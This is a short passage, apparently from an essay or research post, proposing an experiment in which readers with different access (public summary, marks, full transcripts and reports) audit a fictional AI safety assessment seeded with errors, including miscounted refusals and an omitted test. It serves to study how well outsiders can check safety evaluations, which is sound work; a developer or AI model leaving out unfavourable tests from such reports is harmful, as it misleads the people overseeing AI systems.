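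Researchers could test this with much the same method. They could write a fictional safety assessment with planted errors, such as wrong marks, refusals counted as failures and a missing test. Some readers would get the public summary, others the marks, and others the transcripts and internal reports as well. The researchers would then count the errors each group found. The missing test would probably be the hardest to spot, because a reader could check all 200 marks without learning that the company had run another test and left it out.
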